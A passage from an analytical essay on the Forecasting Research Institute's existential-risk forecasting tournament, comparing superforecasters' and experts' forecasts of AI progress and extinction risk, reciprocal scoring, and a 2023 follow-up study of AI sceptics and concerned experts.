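These figures are a rough illustration and do not come from FRI. They are calculated as if each group held one set of beliefs and one of the two views had to be right. But a forecaster who had given each outcome 60% would have easily beaten both groups.

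The short-range forecasts concern only the speed of AI progress. In the closing survey, the groups still disagreed about extinction when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster could therefore accept that AI is advancing much faster than she expected and still estimate a far lower risk of extinction than the experts did.

### Why the groups tied overall

Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical scores across all 38 questions. The most accurate group of tournament participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the study that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate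 technology.

More surprisingly, individual forecasters did not beat either simple rule. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule is almost always right about whether a rare disaster will occur within two years. Thoughtful forecasters score nearly the same, so such questions show little about who understands the subject. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, but few of the questions were about them.

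Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. Medians work well when some people guess too high and others too low, because the errors largely cancel out, but they cannot correct an error that most of the group shares, such as the low probabilities they gave the AI results.

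The tournament's risk estimates are also medians of many opinions, which probably makes them more reliable than one person's guess. But if most superforecasters underestimate AI for the same reason, or most AI experts overestimate its dangers for the same reason, adding more people like them will not correct the error.

### Whether the experts knew AI better

The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' success on AI, which is that they expected faster technological progress in general. Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' had been $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters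 had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The specialists predicted more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but their forecasts were closer to the outcome in only one. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their technology to advance quickly. If so, the AI experts' better scores would be partly due to working in a field that did.

One objection is that the climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so the climate experts' mistake about hydrogen is no evidence that the AI experts misunderstood language models. AI researchers may have had good technical reasons to expect higher scores.

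Comparing each group of specialists on its own subject can't separate these explanations. A better test would look at what the AI experts forecast about hydrogen and what the climate experts forecast about MATH. If the AI experts also expected very cheap hydrogen, they probably tended to expect rapid change in general. If they were cautious about hydrogen and bold only about AI, their success would seem more likely to come from knowledge.

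### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

FRI hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy in the tournament to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters on the resolved questions had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, that would have been a reason to favour low estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no pattern linking participants' accuracy to their estimates of various risks by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates. It also calculated correlation coefficients, which run from −1, where greater accuracy always goes with lower risk estimates, to 1, where it always goes with higher ones. The coefficients were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

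This result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. Even with all 169 participants, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15, positive or negative. Luck in the accuracy scores would also make a real relationship harder to detect, since each person answered only some of the questions and a few unexpected outcomes could change a score considerably. If half the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

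FRI has also learned less than you would expect from the number 38. The AI benchmark results are nearly a single result, and the hydrogen and carbon capture questions may share a cause as well. A person's combined score covers all these subjects, so someone could do well mainly by knowing that nuclear weapons are rarely used.

The questions that have resolved are only distantly related to the ones about 2100. To predict human extinction from a high score on MATH, a forecaster has to believe that rapid progress on benchmarks will continue until AI is far more powerful, that people will then lose control of it, and that it will kill almost everyone despite their efforts to stop it. The outcomes so far test only whether progress was rapid up to 2025.

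### What the superforecasters' forecasts implied about AI timelines

Participants also forecast the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run, and the efficiency of training methods, all of which help determine how fast AI advances. These forecasts give a more detailed picture of what the superforecasters got wrong, because a model can use them to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

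The best-known model of this kind is the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons as guides, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the total performed by animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. In simplified form, the computation available in a given year is

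money spent × operations per dollar × improvement in efficiency since 2020.

When this reaches the required amount, training a transformative system becomes affordable. Because the requirement is uncertain, the model gives a probability for each year.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians where the two were roughly comparable:

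| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the computation needed to halve through better methods | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

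Multiplying the starting cost by the operations per dollar shows that Cotra's largest training run in 2025 would use about 155 times as much computation as the superforecasters' in 2024. Over the next 25 years, her rates imply that computation would double ten times from cheaper computing and ten times from higher spending, a million-fold increase. The superforecasters' rates imply about nine doublings in total, or a roughly 540-fold increase. They expected training methods to improve faster than Cotra did, but this makes up only part of the difference.

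With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The superforecasters' inputs lower these figures to about 20% and 60%. Hadshar translates the result into a median date for transformative AI of about 2090, but her post on AI timelines gives about 2080 for what appears to be the same calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the series repeats 2090, which fits the model's output better, because a straight line between the 35% for 2070 and 60% for 2100 from the superforecasters' inputs crosses 50% in 2088. Cotra's own median was 2050 when she published the model and 2040 after she revised it in 2022.

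Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. FRI asked about retail prices for processors, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this could explain most of the difference in operations per dollar. FRI's question about training methods covered only object recognition in ImageNet photographs, while Cotra wanted a rate of progress for methods that could lead to transformative AI.

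The superforecasters did not forecast how much computation transformative AI would need, so the calculation uses Cotra's estimate. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls this requirement "a very important driver of model outputs". If the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even if computing power grows as slowly as the superforecasters predicted.

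### How the inputs have fared

Two of the superforecasters' inputs had proved wrong before the date they applied to. In 2023, Hadshar compared them with estimates from Epoch and found that computing was already cheaper than the superforecasters had expected for the end of 2024, with the actual price outside their 90% interval. The most expensive training run had also cost more than they forecast. Cotra had made her original forecasts two years before the tournament, with less recent data. Her revised figure for operations per dollar was closer.

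Epoch estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost about $60 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and at their implied rate of growth the cost would reach only about $300 million in 2050. Within a year of the tournament, the largest run had therefore already cost a fifth of the 2050 figure.

Hadshar found that some forecasters had used old data and so had unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did, which accounts for part of the error on prices. The errors on spending had more to do with method. Many participants multiplied the current cost of a large training run by a modest amount. This resembles the no-change rule that did so well across the 38 questions, and is sensible for subjects in which little usually changes.

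Forecasters who expected lower spending argued that the cost of training the largest models seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that good training text was running short. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Another said that researchers might have been showing off and that companies might soon spend more sensibly. Those who expected higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies and between the United States and China, and to the money useful AI would bring in.

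The experts did not foresee the spending boom much better. Hadshar made a second comparison using Epoch's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the computation required from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology. There were too few AI specialists to analyze separately, so "experts" here means experts of every kind, about two-thirds of whom were AI specialists or general existential-risk researchers.

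| Input or output | Epoch's figures | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Yearly multiple from better methods | 1.6 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
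| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending accounts for more of the difference in dates than any other input. The top of the experts' range, 19.5% a year, is well below the bottom of Epoch's. Epoch had the advantage of research published after the tournament closed, and the ranges aren't exactly comparable, since Epoch's are 80% intervals and the participants' are 90% intervals. Still, if the experts had understood in 2022 why AI was about to improve so quickly, they should have expected much faster growth in spending. Their forecasts look more like the superforecasters' with some extra optimism, which weakly supports the idea that they expected more change without knowing exactly where it would come from. The experts were a mixed group, though, and the AI specialists among them may have known more than the group's figures show.

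More recent evidence concerns Cotra's inputs directly and the superforecasters' only by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, draws on John Crox's review of a later version of the model, which used Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she greatly underestimated progress in training methods, expecting them to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. The effective computation available for training grew about 10.7-fold each year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that the models had assumed. With the corrected figures, the later version of the model puts AGI in 2030.

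On training methods, the superforecasters were closer than Cotra. Their halving time of 1.6 years means an improvement of about 54% a year, which is still far too slow but nearer to 200%. They may have been lucky in the question FRI asked them. Cotra started from similar ImageNet data but slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers can make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than on general abilities. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, since according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks at the frontier of AI than on the old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

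The superforecasters were more accurate on this input, but their forecasts as a whole have been too low so far. At their rates, cheaper hardware and higher spending together would increase computing power by about 29% a year. Crox's figures put the actual increase at 3.6-fold a year, including the effect of longer training runs. The superforecasters' rates are averages over 2024 to 2050, so a long slowdown could still bring the actual average down, but early growth has already exceeded their forecasts.

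Most superforecasters probably rejected some assumptions in both models, so a superforecaster could admit to being badly wrong about computing power and still doubt that more of it will transform the economy.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and some of them are about the economy rather than AI progress on benchmarks. FRI will then be able to check forecasts of how many people in rich countries are in the labour force, how much the United States spends on computer research and development, and what share of its economy comes from software and information services. These outcomes could show whether more capable AI has begun to change the economy. Much of the superforecasters' doubt was about this kind of change.

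One of the two questions directly about very powerful AI is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Astral Codex Ten still described AGI in 2026 as something nobody had invented, but the answer depends on Bostrom's judgement. If he does affirm it by then, the likelihood ratio will be nine to one in the experts' favour, though their figure comes from only five people. If he does not, the ratio will be 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favour, or about 1.09, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

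The typical AI expert saw a 5% chance that an advanced AI system would meet FRI's four criteria by 2029, and the typical superforecaster saw a 5% chance by 2035. Here too, an arrival by 2030 would surprise both groups, especially the superforecasters, while the absence of such a system would be consistent with both groups' forecasts.

If no AI catastrophe occurs by 2030, that will be even weaker evidence of which group was more accurate. The median forecast of such a catastrophe was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts, so the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be 0.9999 divided by 0.9965, or about 1.003.

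When FRI uses the 2030 results to repeat its comparison of accuracy and risk estimates, it should have more questions on which the groups clearly disagreed and more outcomes that simply predicting no change would have missed.

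## Predicting other forecasters, and why debate moved few of them

Even the 2030 results will be weak evidence about 2100, so FRI also used a measure of skill that does not require waiting for outcomes. This measure, intersubjective accuracy, is how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Participants who were good at this gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. That is a reason to believe the lower estimates only if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be good at predicting events.

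### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for scoring forecasts on questions that nobody can settle in time to pay forecasters, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

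Suppose the five members of one team put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. Each member of the other team predicts the median of those answers, which is 0.5%. The organiser can pay them the same day, without waiting until 2100, and offers each $100 minus $10 for every squared percentage point of error. Someone who predicted 0.4% missed by 0.1 points and loses $10 × 0.1², or ten cents. Someone who predicted 3% missed by 2.5 points and loses $10 × 2.5², or $62.50.

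The incentives described so far don't require forecasters to think about AI. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they all give the same figure, whichever it is, none of them can gain by changing their answer, so the prize alone gives them no reason to prefer the careful one.

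The careful answer becomes the only stable one if Anna always works hard, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same figure. The blog Astral Codex Ten argued more briefly in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, they should settle on the most accurate answer. The method therefore assumes that your best guess of a skilled group's median is your own best estimate of the truth.

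Karger and colleagues also express this as a model. Each forecaster receives an unbiased but noisy signal of the true answer, θ, and the signal becomes more precise as she puts in more effort, *e*. She then submits the forecast *f* that gives her the highest value of

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*),

where *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right, π is the prize for matching the others, and C(*e*) is what the effort costs her. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

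*f* = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of *f̄*) / (α + π).

If a forecaster thinks the others' signals are as unbiased as her own, her estimate of the risk and her prediction of their average are the same number, and she should report it. A bigger prize also gives her a reason to work harder. But if she puts the risk at 4%, expects the others to average 1% because they haven't thought about it properly, and cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best forecast is 2.5%, halfway between what she believes and what she expects the others to say.

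Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to suspect bias in people with strong records. This argument is weaker for the XPT because the experts had no comparable record and nobody had one for forecasts about 2100. The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same figure looks even weaker, because two groups ended up at 3% and 0.38% after arguing about AI for months.

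The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of the problem by asking for separate answers. It says participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions, so someone who believed the risk was 4% could say so and still predict that the superforecasters would say 0.4%. This made it easier to be candid, but it also meant that a participant's score did not depend directly on their own estimate of the risk.

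### The studies behind the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes by predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say, and a control group entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy.

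The typical person paid to predict superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the typical person in the control group, compared with 0.19 for the typical person paid for accuracy. The difference between the two paid groups could easily be due to chance. They also spent similar amounts of time on the survey, about 44 and 41 minutes. On a second measure, which also accounted for the ranges people gave, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, beating the control group by 0.19 standard deviations rather than 0.29.

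This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder when a real answer exists and they can look up relevant data. It also helped that the superforecasters on the panel beat all the other groups on the main measure, so people who tried to guess the panel's answers were aiming at something close to the truth. The experiment covered less than four weeks, and nobody knows whether a panel's median for 2100 is close to the truth.

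A second study came closer to the XPT's conditions. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the rankings fitted later research, which found only weak effects from banning large gatherings. The forecasters' favourite single policy, a strict three-week stay-at-home order, has had less support.

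The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Skilled forecasters who are paid to predict one another can agree closely and still make forecasts that are far too low, even for the following year.

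In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at about 15%, which would hardly matter for most purposes, but these forecasters had fairly similar views to begin with. Someone whose estimate differed tenfold from the others' would have had much more reason to misreport it.

### Who predicted the others best

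In the XPT, superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, within each group, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk it asked about. The table compares each group's median AI forecasts for 2100 with the medians for its members in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring.

| Group | Catastrophe: everyone | Catastrophe: top fifth | Extinction: everyone | Extinction: top fifth |
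|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

Sixteen superforecasters and five AI experts had reciprocal scores in the top fifth. Those five experts' median for extinction was less than a twelfth of the median for all the AI experts, and below the median for all superforecasters. Within the top fifth, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of less than three, compared with about eight for the full groups. If reciprocal scores identify the best-informed experts, this suggests that they more or less agree with the superforecasters, but the evidence is thin because the median of five forecasts is one person's answer.

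The Forecasting Research Institute says these results would justify giving more weight to low estimates if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, which it considers plausible but unproven over long periods. There is some evidence that they correlate with short-range accuracy. A correlation would be useful because track records take a long time to establish. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, researchers need about a hundred questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the project took nine months to do it.

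Forecasters who gave lower risk estimates tended to be better at predicting other people's forecasts, but as far as FRI could tell from the XPT's resolved questions, they were not better at predicting events.

Forecasters can score well at predicting other people's forecasts by knowing the consensus, whether or not it is right. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that a dam will fail. Ten have read an inspection report and say 30%, and the other ninety say 1%, so the median is 1%. If the ten assume that everybody has read the report, they will predict a median near 30% and score badly, while the uninformed majority will score very well.

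Under the XPT's rules, the ten could have avoided a low score by keeping 30% as their own forecast and predicting 1% for the group. An informed minority scores badly only if it doesn't realise it is a minority. Low scores among people worried about AI are therefore evidence of a mistake, but the mistake may be about what other forecasters had read, or whether they would find it convincing.

Karger and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, in which a forecaster has read an article that she thinks nobody else has found. They addressed it by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the median moves only if the person who finds it shares it and then convinces about half the team. The main arguments about AI risk were already public in 2022, and participants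 disagreed about whether they were any good.

Low estimates might also go with high scores because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If everyone had predicted that the superforecasters agreed with them, people near the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would have scored well and people at 10% badly, whatever the real danger. If that median had been 20%, the same habit would have given more worried people the better scores.

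If this explanation is right, the best scorers' guesses should cluster around 0.38%, but the top superforecasters' median is 0.088%. That may be evidence against the explanation, or it may result from how the guesses were scored. If FRI measured errors in squared percentage points, as in the 2021 study, everyone who guessed well below 1% would have scored almost perfectly, whether they said 0.05% or 0.7%. The median among those forecasters could easily be lower than the whole group's.

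Superforecasters also had a social advantage. Their higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and FRI notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well, which counts modestly in the superforecasters' favour because the experts were predicting their own colleagues. But the experts came from several fields, and a nuclear specialist may have known no more than a superforecaster about what AI researchers would say.

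### How far the forecasts moved

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active. Forecasts could still move within a group without the groups coming closer together. Hadshar gives the change in standard deviation over the tournament for two questions about dates:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
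| Year of advanced AI | 38% narrower (32–34 people) | 35% wider (9 people) |
| Whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists | 42% narrower (27–32 people) | 207% wider (5 people) |

The experts' figures are not enough to conclude that discussion brought the superforecasters together and drove the AI experts apart. One expert changing their mind, or one new participant with unusual views, could account for the entire increase in the experts' standard deviation. Suppose five experts say 40%, 43%, 46%, 49% and 52%. If the lowest drops to 16% and nobody else moves, the standard deviation triples, while the median stays at 46%. On both questions, few people gave FRI both an early and a late forecast, so some of the change probably also comes from who was answering.

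The superforecasters' figures rest on more people and are more likely to reflect a real narrowing, but some people may have followed the group without finding its arguments convincing. A biologist who took part as an expert later wrote that they had little to add on AI questions and had gone along with everyone else's predictions. Another participant recalled people deferring to published estimates and team averages. If superforecasters did the same, their forecasts would have become more alike without anyone learning anything about AI.

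### The journal article's explanation

In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues argue that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their beliefs exactly as much as new evidence requires. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. On this account, people do so more freely when they face less risk of embarrassment. Nobody in the tournament expected to be held to a forecast about 2100, whereas someone who is wrong about next year will soon have to admit it.

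As evidence, the article reports that participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The claim about ideal reasoners depends on their starting estimates. Suppose two people both begin with a 1% estimate of some risk. One sees evidence that triples the odds and moves to about 3%. The other sees evidence that multiplies the odds by 0.38 and moves to about 0.38%. If they share their evidence and the two pieces are independent, each should multiply the original odds by 3 × 0.38, or 1.14, and both will end up at about 1.1%. The XPT groups began discussion with a similar gap but did not converge in this way.

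But if one person starts at 10% and the other at 0.1%, and both see evidence that doubles the odds, they will move to about 18% and 0.2%. Both have reasoned perfectly, yet they are further apart in percentage points. Sharing evidence brings such people together only when there is enough of it to outweigh their starting points, and there is very little direct evidence about an event that has never happened. An ideal reasoner might still move a little because an equally sensible person started somewhere else.

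Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed a pattern that fits this. The groups gave similar answers on questions with a clear historical record, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They diverged on things without precedent, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. People seeking confirmation would produce this pattern, because vague evidence is easier to interpret in favor of what they already believe, but so would people reasoning honestly from different starting points.

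The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts has the same ambiguity. FRI found surprisingly little disagreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on its 45 shorter-range questions, and almost none between superforecasters and experts on how AI systems would score on three benchmarks in 2030. Worried participants would produce this pattern if they exaggerated only where nobody could check, but also if they sincerely expected most of the danger to come later, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to make strange forecasts about 2024.

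"Extreme" also needs a definition, because how extreme a forecast looks depends on whether differences are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts of extinction, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters grows in percentage points, which fits the article's account, but shrinks as a ratio. This comparison does not refute the article's finding, because its category of strong AI-risk proponents is not the same as the AI experts.

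Overestimating other people's forecasts is the stronger evidence, because someone who had listened carefully to sceptical colleagues for months should have known roughly what they thought. You would expect this error from someone who paid attention mostly to agreement. You would also expect it, even without a search for confirming evidence, from someone who works among people worried about AI and takes them as typical, or who is too confident that a good argument will win people over.

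FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that the reason debate moved few forecasters may have little to do with AI in particular. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do. They would then disagree about every long-range danger, and arguments specific to AI would shift them very little.

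### Whether the same account fits the superforecasters

The superforecasters also held to their views, and they too could not expect feedback on their forecasts for 2100. If people feel free to look for support for what they already believe when feedback is so far off, this should apply to sceptics as much as to worried people. A superforecaster who has succeeded for years by expecting dramatic predictions to fail has a motive to defend that expectation, and could easily find past episodes of hype to support it.

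Feedback on rare disasters also favours sceptics, because each year without a disaster can seem to confirm their view, while worried people have to explain why nothing has happened yet. Feedback on the speed of AI progress was informative, and it contradicted the superforecasters more than the experts.

According to Alexander, FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 was released, and found that most did not want to revise their forecasts. This could be stubbornness, but it would also be reasonable for anyone whose low estimate did not depend on slow AI progress.

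One difference favours the superforecasters, who predicted other people's forecasts at least as well as the experts did and so were less likely to have misread the debate. To find out whether either side was mainly looking for support for its own view, researchers would have to examine which arguments people read, answered and ignored. Coders could partially test this by reading the millions of words participants wrote and judging how each person treated opposing arguments, without knowing that person's forecast.

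### What participants thought went wrong

Several participants have described the debate, and most of them blame problems more ordinary than biased reasoning. This handful of the 169 participants chose to write down their recollections and mostly saw only their own teams.

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, published an account on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users often write about AI risk. He thought discussion was fairly productive for a couple of weeks but achieved very little in the rest of the nearly three months allotted to persuasion. He blamed the number of questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least the 15 assigned to them and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours, and how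 suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

McCluskey also found that many superforecasters expected recent progress in AI to disappoint, as earlier advances had, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with someone who found it mysterious how a machine could understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. This suggests that participants could change one another's minds by finding the specific point on which a belief depended, but that the process would be slow, since McCluskey suspected that the man had other objections he never got round to raising.

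McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says its expert sample included researchers from leading AI laboratories, so they may have been on other teams. A more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

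The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement included many complaints about the format. One participant had often changed their mind in conversation, but doubted that they had ever done so in a comment thread where replies arrive hours or days later. They had wanted to set up calls and a chat server. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They had about a dozen teammates, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose notes seemed hastily written, and they thought teams of three to five would have worked better.

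Other participants described very little engagement. One, whom FRI had apparently counted as a superforecaster though he considered his qualifications weak, estimated that only a third of his group took part in discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Some participants had better experiences, and one found that most of the best discussion came in the later stages.

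One participant thought that experts leaving the tournament had contributed to the lack of agreement, but less than other causes had. In this participant's view, experts tended to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and grouping people into teams under those labels may have made both sides more stubborn. FRI's design makes this hard to check, because every participant spent the early stages with their own group before meeting the other. A tournament that mixed some teams from the start could show whether the labels mattered.

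Alexander, who did not take part, concluded that the disagreement was real, and rejected bad incentives and foolish forecasters as explanations for the result. But he thought that many participants were new to the case for AI risk, and that they had too little time to absorb it in a few months while also discussing dozens of other questions. He was also unimpressed by the sceptical arguments McCluskey reported. He was not a neutral judge of those arguments, since his own estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 33%, and the tournament persuaded him to lower it only to between 20% and 25%. One of his readers replied that the case for AI risk is simple enough for a child to follow, and that the sceptics had understood it and found it implausible.

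FRI found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which suggests that thin engagement was not the main problem. However, those participants had to use the same slow threads and cover the same long list of questions as everyone else. If the format was the problem, as the complaints about it suggest, the two sides should come closer together when they have more time, fewer questions and a chance to talk directly. FRI arranged a discussion of that kind in 2023, devoted entirely to AI.

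## The follow-up study of AI sceptics and AI-concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

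In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues consider four explanations for the gap: the two sides might not have understood each other, might expect different things to happen by 2030, might expect different things to happen over a much longer period, or might disagree about matters much broader than AI. FRI's team later published a journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

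### Who took part and what they did

FRI drew the sceptics from the XPT. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed FRI's staff or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, to recommend people, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected everyone in this group to put the risk above 10%. Several of them had public records of accurate short-range forecasting.

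The gap was far wider than in the XPT because FRI chose people for their opposing views. The concerned group's initial median was 250 times the sceptics', while the median for the tournament's AI experts was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The study's question also differed from the XPT's. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of its 2022 level). The XPT counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, even a brief one. A collapse that left 500,000 people with no prospect of recovery would therefore count in the study but not as extinction in the XPT, while a brief fall to 4,000 would count only in the XPT.

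XPT participants had complained about slow comment threads and too many questions. In the follow-up study, FRI paid people by the hour to discuss one subject. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, as well as an online forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

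The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading and sessions, so the study was a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

### How little the forecasts moved

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were taking the risk more seriously than some of these participants had expected. One of the three attributed the change to thinking harder about regulation, which the discussions may have prompted. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

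Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. Their median estimate rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so there is no clear sign that 80 hours of work made them more worried.

Small shifts are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars in such projects thought they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas FRI's participants could do little more than exchange arguments.

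FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so they still disagreed greatly about a disaster that would leave billions alive. Dividing the final medians for existential catastrophe by these figures gives about 12% for the sceptics and 62% for the concerned group. This rough calculation suggests that the concerned participants thought an AI that killed most people would probably kill the rest or leave humanity unable to recover. The XPT's AI experts seem to have thought survivors were much more likely, although the tournament's catastrophe question had a lower threshold of 10%.

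### Whether the two sides understood each other

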